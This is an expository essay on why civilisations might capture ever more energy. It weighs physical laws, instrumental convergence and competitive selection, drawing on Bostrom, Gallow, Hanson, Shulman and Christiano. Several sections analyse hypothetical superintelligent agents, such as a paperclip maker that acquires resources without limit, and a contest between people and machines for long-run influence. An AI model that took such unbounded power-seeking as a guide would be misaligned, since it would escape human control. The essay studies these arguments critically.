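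Suppose the agent is easy to please and considers three of the four outcomes perfect and one worthless. The first position lets it rule out the worthless one, for an expected utility of 1, while the second gives it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one perfect outcome and three worthless ones, gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second. Neither position is therefore more powerful for both agents. A civilisation deciding between a small, secure energy reserve and a larger but riskier supply could face a similar choice.

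Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, so such an agent will usually want this power unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

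His argument works best for a singleton able to spread through a galaxy. Even then, the first exception could matter a great deal, because an agent might get almost everything it wanted with one planet's energy and then gain very little from more power over the rest of the galaxy.

### Which goals count

Infinitely many possible goals favour capturing a star, and infinitely many favour leaving it alone, so "most goals" has no meaning until someone says how likely each goal is. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assigns these probabilities in the way he considers most natural. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Averaged over all draws, she likes every possible outcome equally. Her liking for an outcome is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and is independent of how much she likes any other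 outcome.

Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that in any single decision Sia is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. If the options are to capture a star or to leave it, the odds are even. With three or more options, he finds a modest bias towards those that leave less to chance. In one illustration, she chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, depending on how uncertain their results are. This bias could favour using more energy or less, since stockpiling fuel might make the future more predictable, while sending out machines that copy themselves might make it less so.

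An obvious reply is that a single decision is the wrong test, since an agent captures energy to use later. Gallow also examines sequences of decisions, and finds a bias towards choices that leave Sia with more choices later. He warns that this differs from a bias towards acquiring resources, although the two may overlap.

Another reply is that real goals have more structure than Sia's desires. Someone who wants 100 paperclips very much will probably be fairly pleased with 99, but Gallow's random draw treats those outcomes as unrelated. Gallow has answered such criticism by asking which probabilities he should use instead. One option, from Arbital, is to write utility functions as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, discard those too demanding to use, and call a strategy convergent if at least 90 per cent of the rest favour it. But the threshold is arbitrary, as Arbital admits,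 and the test relies on an intuitive judgement of what the programs would favour, not on a count.

The earlier choice between one planet-bound arrangement and three that need a star shows how much the assumption matters. If the agent's liking for each arrangement is independent of the others, its favorite needs the star three times in four. If the agent cares far more about whether the star is still there than about anything else, the three arrangements that need the star all rank above the planet-bound one or all rank below it, and the odds drop to even. But if the agent doesn't care about the star at all, and could do everything with the star's power that it could do without it, capturing the star is never the worse choice as long as the agent gives up nothing to do so. The same argument can therefore give any probability from one-half to certainty, depending on how often agents care about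 stars.

Gallow also disputes the step from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try for it, because he values the time it would take more and might fail anyway. People sometimes answer that a superintelligent agent would have to give up much less to acquire resources. Gallow objects that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this answer assumes something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. This is a fair criticism of claims that expansion requires no sacrifice. It has less force against the physical part of the argument, because a collector that returns more energy than it took to build leaves its owner with more energy, whatever the owner wants.

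### More energy than what?

Electricity is useful for most purposes, and anyone with a surplus can sell it and buy something else. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, uses energy to show why the convergence argument is so tempting, and then argues that it depends on a vague idea of what it means for an action to promote a goal. (The part about selling wouldn't apply to a singleton anyway, unless it had someone to trade with.)

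On one common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. If that baseline were doing nothing, doing nothing could never promote a goal, yet it does when a job applicant is certain to get the post by keeping quiet. Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative, so that an action promotes a goal compared with some other action.

Acquiring a star's power rather than none would help with almost any goal, but acquiring it rather than a planet's power would help only with goals that a planet's power can't serve just as well. The energy-capture forecast depends on the second comparison, but most of its intuitive support comes from the first. Extra resources make no difference to some goals. Sharadin's example is buying a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, which is as easy with one dollar as with a million.

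Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. Having an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which the shopper has the gum, so on this view the dollar doesn't promote the goal. But filling a car with petrol also doesn't make the world much more like one in which the driver is at a sister's wedding. An account that doesn't count petrol as a means of getting there seems too narrow for predicting whether agents will want energy. Sharadin notes that the view's defenders usually add that raising the chance of success is another way to promote a goal, which leads back to the question of alternatives.

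Bostrom's usual examples, such as calculating decimals of pi, are open-ended, so more energy would always be of some use. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that even for an open-ended goal, having extreme resources is different from pursuing them, because an attempt to get them can fail in ways a more modest attempt would not.

His argument works against anyone who goes straight from "energy is useful" to "agents will want a star". It is weaker against the formal versions of the argument, which already compare each plan with its alternatives. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main theorem, for instance, using a region's energy has to be better than every plan that leaves the region alone. Arbital gives a simpler condition. An agent will use every joule it can get if, for any plan it might follow, there is a better plan that uses one more joule.

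A paperclip maker with no upper limit on how many paperclips it wants meets that condition as long as it can get the other materials it needs. The person who wants gum seems not to meet it, but Sharadin's example depends partly on the words "right now". With enough time, an extra joule might make the person very slightly more likely to succeed.

### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom uses this possibility to argue that even an agent with a very limited goal could acquire resources without end. Suppose it wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to check repeatedly. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking, and keep gathering resources to do so, as long as no alternative offered a higher expected utility.

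Everything here depends on the cost. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose that with a supply of E watts the agent's risk of failure is 1/E. At 1,000 watts, for example, it has one chance in a thousand of having got something wrong. Doubling the supply reduces the risk from 1/E to 1/(2E), so the gain is

1/E − 1/(2E) = 1/(2E)

Suppose that each doubling also has a downside of 10⁻⁹ on the same scale, such as a one-in-a-billion chance that the new machinery runs out of control and melts the paperclips. The agent will keep doubling only while 1/(2E) is greater than 10⁻⁹, so it stops when E is about 5 × 10⁸ watts, or 500 megawatts, roughly the output of one fairly large power station. If doubling had no downside, the agent would never stop, because 1/(2E) is always greater than zero.

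For this agent to expand its energy supply to the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the last doubling would have to have less than about a 2.6 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of harming the paperclips. It seems unlikely that any real agent could be that confident that building a Dyson sphere would not harm 32 paperclips. But the agent can't assume that keeping its current supply is safe either. If a larger supply also protected the paperclips from asteroids or thieves, the risk of failure might fall more slowly than 1/E, and the agent would expand its supply further before stopping.

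The stopping point also depends on how quickly energy loses its usefulness. With the same cost of 10⁻⁹ per doubling, four agents would behave very differently:

| What E watts are worth to the agent | Gain from doubling | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| E, as for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible | E | Never |
| 1, less a risk of failure of 1/E | 1/(2E) | About 500 megawatts |
| 1, less a risk of failure that halves with every extra kilowatt | Close to the whole remaining risk | About 30 kilowatts |
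| 1 as soon as it has a kilowatt, and no more after that | 0 | 1 kilowatt |

If doubling involved no loss, the second and third agents would never stop either, and the fourth would be indifferent to continuing. Assuming a constant loss per doubling also favors expansion, because each doubling adds twice as much machinery as the last. If the loss were instead 10⁻⁹ for every watt added, the agent whose risk is 1/E would stop at about 22 kilowatts.

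Machines that copy themselves would make it plausible that each doubling of energy use takes the same effort and risk as the last, or perhaps less, though never none. An agent that cares only about its paperclips won't mind using energy it has no other use for, but it should mind any added risk to the paperclips, however small.

Discounting the future further reduces how much energy an agent with a limited goal will seek. Bostrom's point that discounting need never stop expansion holds for an agent that wants unlimited energy, because a star has enough energy to outweigh the delay before a probe produces any benefit. For the agent with 32 paperclips, that delay can be reason enough not to expand.

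Suppose that agent discounts at 5 per cent a year, so that the wait for energy from the nearest star divides the value of any gain by about a billion. If the agent loses 10⁻⁹ now by launching a probe that would eventually double its energy supply, the launch is worthwhile only if it starts with less than half a watt, so it would never send one. Bostrom himself lists a discount rate high enough to discourage investment among the reasons a singleton might decide not to develop some technology.

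### Goals and situations that break the pattern

An agent that values untouched nature may give up energy it could easily use. How much it gives up depends on what it wants to protect. A civilisation that wanted to preserve only its own sun might still enclose many other stars, but one that wanted to preserve every star would have to find its energy elsewhere. Arbital describes a different exception, an agent that wants to change the world as little as possible and has a task it can finish with limited effort in a limited region and time. Without such a task, even a cautious agent might always find a use for more energy. Arbital expects an agent with both features to take only the minimum it needs, but it also expects such agents to be rare unless someone deliberately designs them.

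Other exceptions depend on the agent's situation. Bostrom accepts that agents without the technology to gather resources easily, or to turn raw matter and energy into something useful, may often find expansion not worth the effort. The same can be true of an agent that arrives after rivals have taken everything within reach. If an agent merely suspects that powerful rivals exist, Bostrom thinks its reasons become complicated in ways that nobody fully understands. It might arm itself, or it might avoid building anything that others could see.

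A singleton has no rivals, but Bostrom suggests that a world government unsure of its own stability might still avoid useful technology that would help rebels. Colonies around distant stars could pose the same danger, since their founders would have little control over them once the colonies had power of their own. A singleton might also be bound by an earlier promise not to develop something, even after the promise has become inconvenient.

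Some agents don't maximise anything. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is 1/E and it is content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success. It stops at 1,000 watts, even if more energy is free, because it only needs a plan that is good enough. Thorstad notes that many arguments for convergence assume that advanced agents will have goals and optimise for them, which is not obvious. Tarsney makes the assumption himself but doubts a common argument for it, that competition or training would weed out every agent that failed to maximise expected utility.

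Tarsney also mentions agents that dislike seeking power, whatever it would bring them. If some agents might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to it, nobody could be certain that a given agent would choose more power. He suggests that the weaker forms of convergence might survive, because if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. That argument requires complete ignorance, so it no longer applies once we learn that a civilisation has a long tradition of restraint, or that a machine's designers trained it to keep its demands small.

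Arbital, which is among the more confident sources on convergence, makes a similar point with an oak tree. If you love a particular oak, you won't cut it down for timber, even if most other goals you might have had would favour doing so. The entry therefore warns against reading convergence, which describes the space of possible agents, as a prediction about the future. Designers might deliberately build machines with limited tasks that have no use for vast resources, though they may not try, or may not succeed.

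The energy-capture forecast is about what civilisations will actually do, so it can't rest on convergence alone. Even if 90 per cent of possible goals would lead an agent to enclose its star, anywhere from none to all of the actual civilisations could do so. The proportion would depend on which goals their members and machines acquired through evolution, upbringing or design, and on whether competition later eliminated the civilisations that sought less energy.

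## Competition and selection as a third explanation

Suppose that 99 of 100 equal states keep their energy use constant, while the hundredth raises its own by 2 per cent a year. After about 230 years, the hundredth uses as much as all the others together, and the growth rate of the total keeps getting closer to 2 per cent. No law of physics required the total to rise, and none of the 99 found a use for more energy. The hundredth state may have had a good reason to grow, or it may have grown out of habit.

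According to the selection explanation, energy capture grows because those who capture more come to outweigh or replace those who capture less. Suppose one of 100 states captures ever more energy while the other 99 do not. The 99 states' share of the total shrinks, but they can go on living as before unless the growing state also takes their land and fuel, in which case they lose everything. Total energy capture can therefore rise as forecast even if the 99 only lose share, but a forecast that nearly every surviving civilisation will capture energy on a vast scale is correct only if those that capture less disappear or change.

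### Lotka's argument and its conditions

The American biophysicist Alfred Lotka began his 1922 paper *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* with a remark by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann that living things struggle for available energy, now called free energy. Lotka inferred that organisms better at capturing this energy and using it to survive and reproduce should increase relative to others.

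That alone would only move energy from one species to another. The total grows when some energy is going unused. If a plant arises that can live on bare rock, selection will preserve it, and more sunlight will flow through living things. The flow can also rise without any increase in living matter, if that matter is replaced faster. Lotka's example was American farming, which then produced about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year, enough for 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, they could feed 210 million people with no more crop standing in the fields on average.

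Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of energy through living things, as far as the constraints allow, though he left open what exactly counted as a constraint. The flow can increase only if there is matter to build organisms from and energy that nothing has yet tapped. He also warned that evolution need not maximise the flow, because selection can only work on the variants that arise. But he thought suitable organisms would probably turn up sooner or later, given the enormous number of possible ones. He expected the most economical organism to win when the energy supply is fixed. If the supply can expand, economy still helps, but of two equally economical species, the one better at tapping new sources should prevail.

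Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Lotka claimed less. Physics implies that an organism needs free energy to live, but not that an organism with more energy will leave more descendants.

Gianinetti (2026), in *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power*, argues that the inference is weakest where it assumes that the fastest grower is also the best competitor, and calls that assumption "usually wrong". The microbe that grows fastest on a dish of nutrients will cover most of it at first. Once the dish is full, that microbe can spread further only by displacing its neighbours, some of which may make antibiotics. Trees put much of their energy into wood, which slows their growth but lets them hold their place in the light for centuries.

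The process needs no foresight or goals. The lineage of the plant on the bare rock only has to differ from others in how much energy it captures, pass the difference on, and turn the extra energy into more plants.

### Odum and Pinkerton's 50 per cent

Lotka's argument doesn't settle whether it is better for an organism to use energy quickly or economically. The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton took up this question in 1955. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, report that Odum had been puzzled by how inefficient photosynthesis is. He and Pinkerton answered that the systems that survive are those that deliver the most useful power, and that these run at about half the highest possible efficiency.

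Their central result is easiest to see in an electric circuit. A battery of voltage V has some internal resistance r, and it drives a load of resistance R, such as a motor. The current is V/(r + R), so the load receives

P = V²R / (r + R)²

The efficiency η is the fraction of the battery's output that reaches the load, which is R/(r + R). Writing the power in terms of η gives

P = (V²/r) × η(1 − η)

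This is greatest when η is one-half, which means that R equals r. A 10-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm behaves as follows:

| Load | Power drawn from the battery | Power reaching the load | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ohms (a short circuit) | 100 W | 0 W | 0% |
| 0.25 ohms | 80 W | 16 W | 20% |
| 1 ohm | 50 W | 25 W | 50% |
| 4 ohms | 20 W | 16 W | 80% |
| 9 ohms | 10 W | 9 W | 90% |

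Selection can favour the 1-ohm load over the more efficient 4-ohm load when they share a supply, because each can take whatever the other leaves. Suppose both draw on a store of 1,000 joules, each through its own 1-ohm connection. Together they draw 70 watts and empty the store in about 14 seconds, by which time the 1-ohm load has received 357 joules and the 4-ohm load 229. If each had its own 1,000-joule store, the 4-ohm load would eventually receive 800 joules and the 1-ohm load only 500. Lotka's rule that a fixed supply favours efficiency therefore seems to hold only if each organism's share is secure.

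The short circuit in the table dissipates the most energy but delivers no useful power, so maximizing useful power is different from maximizing entropy production. The silver chains in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* ended up close to a short circuit. *What did Lotka really say?* finds that Lotka's principle becomes one about entropy production only under rather strict extra conditions.

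Power peaks at 50 per cent efficiency only when the source is fixed. If the battery's internal resistance fell to 0.1 ohms, the 1-ohm load would receive 83 watts at 91 per cent efficiency, so an organism that can improve its connection to the source gains both power and efficiency. The peak also differs from 50 per cent in Odum and Pinkerton's own illustration, a pulley on which a falling basket of rocks raises a basket of coal. Hall and McWhirter write that the pulley does useful work fastest when the rocks weigh about twice as much as the coal, but by Newton's laws, without friction, it does so when the coal weighs 62 per cent as much as the rocks. Gianinetti accordingly says that no single curve relates power to efficiency in living systems.

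The evidence that selection maximises useful power is thin. Hall has written that Odum never really tested the principle and sometimes said that testing it directly would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Hall and two colleagues later measured forests at different heights on a mountain in Puerto Rico. They found that net photosynthesis, the energy left after the forest's respiration, peaked at a middle elevation, as they had predicted. But heat speeds up respiration in the lowlands and cloud dims the light near the top, so the peak could occur even if more powerful forests had never displaced less powerful ones. In *Ecology, thermodynamics and H.T. Odum's conjectures*, Månsson and McGlade concluded that data and models contradict the principle at many scales, and that it can't be a general rule of evolution.

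The energy-capture forecast could hold even if this principle is wrong. It requires only that those who tap unclaimed energy tend to gain on those who don't, not that the survivors run at maximum power.

### From organisms to civilisations

Odum extended the argument to human societies. He believed people were free to choose how much fossil fuel to use, but that as long as fuel was abundant, societies that used more would overtake those that held back. Once fuel became scarce, he expected selection to favour thrifty societies. In space, energy would stay abundant for a very long time, since the energy of almost every star that astronomers can see appears to go unused.

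In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled competition for those stars. In his model, "seeds" travel between stars, found colonies and build more seeds. The colonists' values vary or mutate, and each colony can act on its own. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unreached star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. If this continues long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose way of life advances it fastest, whatever the original colonists wanted. Hanson writes in *The Great Filter* that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

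He finds the winning strategy by maximising the average speed of advance:

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Here x is the distance a seed travels, T is the time between the founding of one colony and the next, and G is the average number of successful new colonies each colony founds. At the front, G falls to exactly 1. If colonies there regularly founded two others, some could launch seeds earlier with fewer resources, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. In the model, colonies at the front grow enormously and then lose almost all the seeds they launch.

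Suppose a colony launches a trillion seeds and one survives. If the risk of destruction is the same in every light-year, the colony needs to launch only a million seeds that are twice as hard to destroy, or a thousand that are twice as hard again, for one to survive. Colonies at the front would therefore put much of their resources into tougher seeds. The paper's title refers to this use of unowned resources, which gives no one anything except a slightly better place in the race.

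In the model, few colonists would stay far behind the front, and Hanson expects those who did to hurry after it rather than begin slow projects that produce large visible structures, so the model doesn't predict a galaxy full of Dyson spheres. A wave of colonists could pass through a region and leave vast resources unused, including lone stars like the Sun. Competition for speed therefore supports a forecast of expansion better than one of steadily rising energy use around each star.

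The strength of selection also depends on the number of generations. Colonists who crossed the Milky Way in hops of ten light-years would found about 10,000 colonies, one after another, giving faster lineages many chances to emerge. *Space races* points out that settlers who make long trips, as in its own model, go through only a few generations, so competition among them might lead to different strategies.

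Some astronomers have argued that selection favours restraint. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who expected that only civilisations that overcame their urge for material growth would survive, and Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons. Gianinetti makes a similar point about ecosystems, where a species that weakens the system it lives in eventually reduces its own supply of energy. Even if these arguments are right about most civilisations, one expansionist civilisation in a million that survived the dangerous period could claim more stars than all the restrained survivors together.

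The grabby-aliens model, which Hanson and three colleagues published in 2021, builds on that asymmetry. A "grabby" civilisation expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents new civilisations from arising there. The model has three parameters: how often such civilisations appear, how steeply that rate rises with time, and how fast they expand. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations already fill 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that humanity might meet one between 200 million and two billion years from now.

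We might not see expanding civilisations yet. If one set out from a billion light-years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, its light would reach Earth only about 110 million years before it did. Later observers would mostly see territory that belonged to expanders, even if only one civilisation in a thousand had expanded and the rest still lived quietly around their own stars. Expansion could therefore become the typical sight without expanders displacing their neighbours, though the model does assume that some civilisations expand and keep going.

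### Whether competition selects goals as well

Competition may favour certain behaviour without favouring the goals behind it, but the philosopher Nick Land believes it favours both. He argues that Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only final goals that matter, because nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating a means. In his view, a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete any mind that must also serve an outside purpose.

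According to a 2026 defence of this view, a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible but would be at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human concept, so each time the machine's understanding of physics changed, it would have to work out again what counted as a paperclip, and then keep pursuing that goal. A rival whose only goal was greater capability would have less of this work to do. If the competition were ruthless enough, even a small extra burden could decide who wins.

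The argument depends on how large that burden is, and the defence gives no figure. "Intelligence" and "capability" are human notions too, so a machine that valued them might also have to reinterpret its goal as it learned more. The defence also cites human history, in which drives that evolved for food and status developed into the pursuit of mathematics and space travel. That is some evidence that goals change as intelligence grows. But people invented contraception even though selection has rewarded reproduction for as long as there has been life. They pursue goals that selection never favoured for their own sake, and modern technology is only a few centuries old, so it is too early to say whether competition will remove those goals.

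The researcher Carl Shulman makes the opposing argument with two imaginary civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can use their probes to spread just as the Locusts do, and start creating happy lives only after claiming all the territory they can reach.

The Eudaimonian probe must carry an extra instruction about what to do at the end. Shulman supposes that this adds a billionth to the probe's stored information, which is a small part of its mass, and so slows the probe by perhaps one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, much less than the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. Ordinary accidents of the journey would matter more. But a slowdown of one part in a thousand would put them ten million light-years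 behind, about four times the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda, and the Locusts would reach most distant galaxies first.

In an infinite universe with resources everywhere, any slowdown would eventually decide the race. But the expansion of our universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. As that end approaches, burning resources for extra speed gains less and less, and the Eudaimonians can stop. In reply to Shulman, Hanson largely accepted the argument, provided that the patient colonists held a large share of the original front and had a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

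The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalised the idea as the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that an agent can copy any strategy that another agent with different goals uses to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain influence in proportion to the resources it started with. In the example of the hundred states, the other 99 could also grow by 2 per cent a year, keep 99 per cent of the total for as long as growth lasted, and then use their share for whatever they wanted. The name comes from game theory proofs that one player can do at least as well as the other by borrowing the other's strategy. Christiano calls it an assumption because it can fail, and he was mainly interested in how it might fail in a contest between people and machines.

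It could fail through copying errors. If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of passing on an altered goal, a line of 10,000 colonies would have about a 99 per cent chance of keeping the original goal to the end. If the chance were one in a thousand, the original goal would almost certainly be lost. Shulman expects digital probes to copy much more accurately than living things, because they can compare several copies of their instructions and correct the differences. Altered colonies would also matter less if their new goals gave them no real advantage in speed.

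Patience works only if owners can hold their territory until they want to use it. If defending it against raiders took most of a star's output, the Eudaimonians would win the race but have little left for happy lives. Nobody knows how such a war would go, but Shulman thinks that the distances between stars favour the defender, and that colonists under threat could at least use their resources quickly.

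Even if Shulman and Christiano are right, their argument doesn't apply to every goal. An agent that wants a garden tended this year, or discounts the future steeply, won't postpone its reward for a billion years. One that wants every star left untouched can't copy the Locusts without defeating its purpose. Competition may barely change the mix of goals among patient agents that can use whatever they capture, but it would still remove most of the influence of other agents. Land is therefore right that competition selects among goals, though perhaps only by ruling some out.

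Land, Shulman and Christiano all expect the agents that matter in the long run to expand, so they disagree about energy less than they seem to. Land expects these agents to value expansion and intelligence for their own sake, while Shulman and Christiano think that an agent with quite different values could pursue both for as long as it had to compete.

### What changes under a singleton

A singleton, such as a world government, has no rivals, so selection no longer gives it a reason to grow. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete. A singleton would extend that coordination to everyone. A world government could keep total energy use from rising by forbidding any state to increase its own.

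Future energy capture would then depend on what the singleton wanted. It might still enclose its star for the instrumental reasons Bostrom gives, or it might decide that it had enough energy. A singleton that emerged after centuries of unrestrained competition would probably have goals that had helped it win, whereas one that formed early could lock in goals that later competition would have removed.

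The 2026 defence of Land answers that a singleton would still need ever more intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. But these are reasons to want intelligence as a means. A singleton that neglected these tasks might fail, but no competitor would replace it until a challenger appeared.

Expansion could create that challenger, because distant colonies would be hard to control. A singleton that sent an order to a colony 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for a reply. It could spread without reviving competition if its colonies kept their founding goals, but if their goals diverged, Hanson's conditions would be met again, with varied values, independent colonies and unclaimed stars ahead. A singleton that stayed on its home planet would avoid that danger, but it may still have rivals in other galaxies. It could use little energy until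 one of them arrived.

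## Where the three explanations predict different behaviour

The energy-capture forecast and the claim that capable agents will seek energy because it is useful cover different things, involve different quantities and fail under different conditions, even though the second can look like the first with a reason added. These differences help identify cases where a law of physics, the usefulness of energy and competition would lead to different behaviour.

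### Whether the forecast restates the instrumental claim

The forecast concerns civilisations and agents that will exist. The instrumental claim covers any agent with goals, including many that nobody will ever build, but not matter without goals. A law of maximum entropy production would cover all of these. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* applies a single law to both civilisations and silver flakes in alcohol. The instrumental claim can't explain how the flakes behave, because they have no goals that energy could serve.

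Forecasts on the Kardashev scale are of the power a civilisation uses, in watts. The instrumental claim is about the resources an agent can draw on, including matter, space, time and energy, even in fuel it hasn't burned. A civilisation that owned a galaxy but used hardly any of its energy would fit the instrumental claim and still rank near the bottom of Kardashev's scale.

A physical law has no exceptions while its conditions hold, so a single civilisation that could have dissipated energy faster but didn't would refute a law of fastest dissipation. Instrumental convergence allows many exceptions. The forecast can also be right despite some exceptions, but not if most lasting civilisations stop growing.

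The forecast "humanity will command the Sun's output in 3,200 years" includes an amount and a date. The instrumental claim "more energy would help humanity do most things it might want" includes neither, and would be true even if humanity died out next year. But it does include a reason for wanting energy, which the forecast lacks, and without that reason we can't explain when an agent would stop seeking more. The two claims are therefore different, and the forecast follows from the instrumental claim only with further premises about which agents will exist, what they will want and what they will be able to build.

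In three situations, the explanations lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If a law favours the fastest dissipation | If agents want energy as a means | If competition drives growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilisation can keep fuel for later | It burns the fuel now | It keeps the fuel if later use serves its goal better | It keeps only what it can defend |
| It learns to do the same work with half the energy | It still uses all the energy it can | It uses less if its wants are limited | It spends the saving on growth or loses ground to those that do |
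| It has no rivals and already has what it wants | It captures more | It stops | It is under no pressure to grow |

### Saving energy for a colder universe

People already store energy on purpose. The United States has kept hundreds of millions of barrels of crude oil in salt caverns for decades, although it could have burned them.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, took the idea of saving to an extreme. They were looking for a reason why we see no aliens, and suggested that old civilisations have already claimed their territory and are waiting for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. The argument runs:

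1. By Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature.
2. Cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings takes energy, so it is most efficient to use the coldest surroundings available. In the long run these will be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 kelvin.
3. As the universe expands, this radiation cools. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will reach a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin.
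4. A joule will then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today.
5. A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should therefore gather resources early, before the expansion carries them out of reach, and spend them late.

With a gain that large, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy at the end of the wait, would power more computation than the observable universe would today. But a computer running at the lowest temperature would need about 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a more realistic version that works at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, a temperature the background radiation will reach in about 270 billion years. The gain is only about 300 million-fold. This civilisation would hold a supercluster of galaxies and run on about 10¹⁰ watts, the output of a large power plant. On Sagan's formula it would rate K = 0.4, compared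 with 0.73 for humanity now.

The hypothesis rests on the instrumental claim, since Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. It also requires something close to a singleton, because a faction that started early would waste the resources the rest were saving, and a rival could take them. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the sleeping civilization would leave machines to guard against both.

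Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the thermodynamics. Erasing a bit moves entropy out of the computer's memory, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things that are not yet in equilibrium and can still take in entropy. If a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one, it can run an engine between them and use the work to pump entropy from its memory into the cold one until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase this way is

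N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the present entropy of the two objects together and S_max is their entropy once they have reached the same temperature. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

Waiting becomes worthwhile only when a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. If that temperature is 300 kelvin, then by Bennett and colleagues' formula for this stage, waiting for the sky to cool from 3 kelvin to 3 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin would multiply the number of erasures the civilisation could still perform by about 100 million. Even then, they point out, it could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a box and using it as a new cold object. This would require more matter, so the cooling of the sky is a further reason to seize as much of the universe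 as possible.

The two sides therefore agree about capturing energy but disagree about when to spend it. Bennett and colleagues add that their whole argument applies equally to a civilisation with goals other than computing, such as rearranging galaxies as works of art.

By Bennett and colleagues' reasoning, a planner would have reason to put out stars it wasn't using, because their escaping light is a loss. Sandberg and colleagues think this would hardly be worth the trouble for a civilisation able to turn any matter into energy, because stars lose so little of their mass by shining. A civilisation that could get energy only from fusion would care much more, since the stars would be burning its fuel. Neither side expects a planner to burn fuel simply because it can. If astronomers found a region where somebody was putting out stars and storing the hydrogen, that would be hard to reconcile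 with a law of fastest dissipation.

### More result from each joule

A household that replaces a 60-watt bulb with a 9-watt LED gets about the same light from 15 per cent of the electricity. If it wants only the light, its energy use falls. An agent with an open-ended goal would use the other 51 watts for something else, so a drop in energy use after efficiency improves suggests that wants are limited. A law of fastest dissipation does not explain the drop.

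Efficiency doesn't always distinguish the explanations, however. A civilisation that radiates P watts of waste heat at temperature T produces entropy at a rate of about P/T. Landauer's limit allows it at most P/(kT ln 2) erasures a second, which is P/T divided by a constant. An agent that wanted as many erasures per second as possible would therefore also try to produce entropy as fast as possible, and an observer could not tell whether it was pursuing that goal or obeying the law.

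For the same reason, measuring the temperature of a Dyson sphere would do little to show which explanation is right. Wright and colleagues expect waste heat at roughly 150 to 600 kelvin. Cooling a sphere from 290 to 29 kelvin would require a vastly larger surface. The maximum share of starlight it could turn into work would rise only from 95 to 99.5 per cent, but it could perform ten times as many bit erasures. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a long-lived civilisation short of energy would choose the cold design, while one short of building material would stay hot. With the same starlight, the rate of computation grows only as the fourth root of the structure's mass, so doubling the rate takes 16 times the mass. The cold design also produces more entropy, so either a patient computer builder or a law of maximum entropy production could lead to it.

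Speed is a better test than temperature. Bennett and colleagues note that driving a computation forward faster creates more friction, while running it slowly leaves more time for errors that the machine must then correct. If each operation takes a time t, the entropy produced per operation is roughly

a/t + bt

where a depends on friction and b on the error rate. This is lowest when t = √(a/b). Running ten times faster than that would produce about five times as much entropy per operation, and about fifty times as much per second. A planner with a fixed stock of free energy and no deadline would run at the slower speed even if its machines could go faster. A law that favoured the fastest dissipation would favour the faster one.

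### Restraint without rivals

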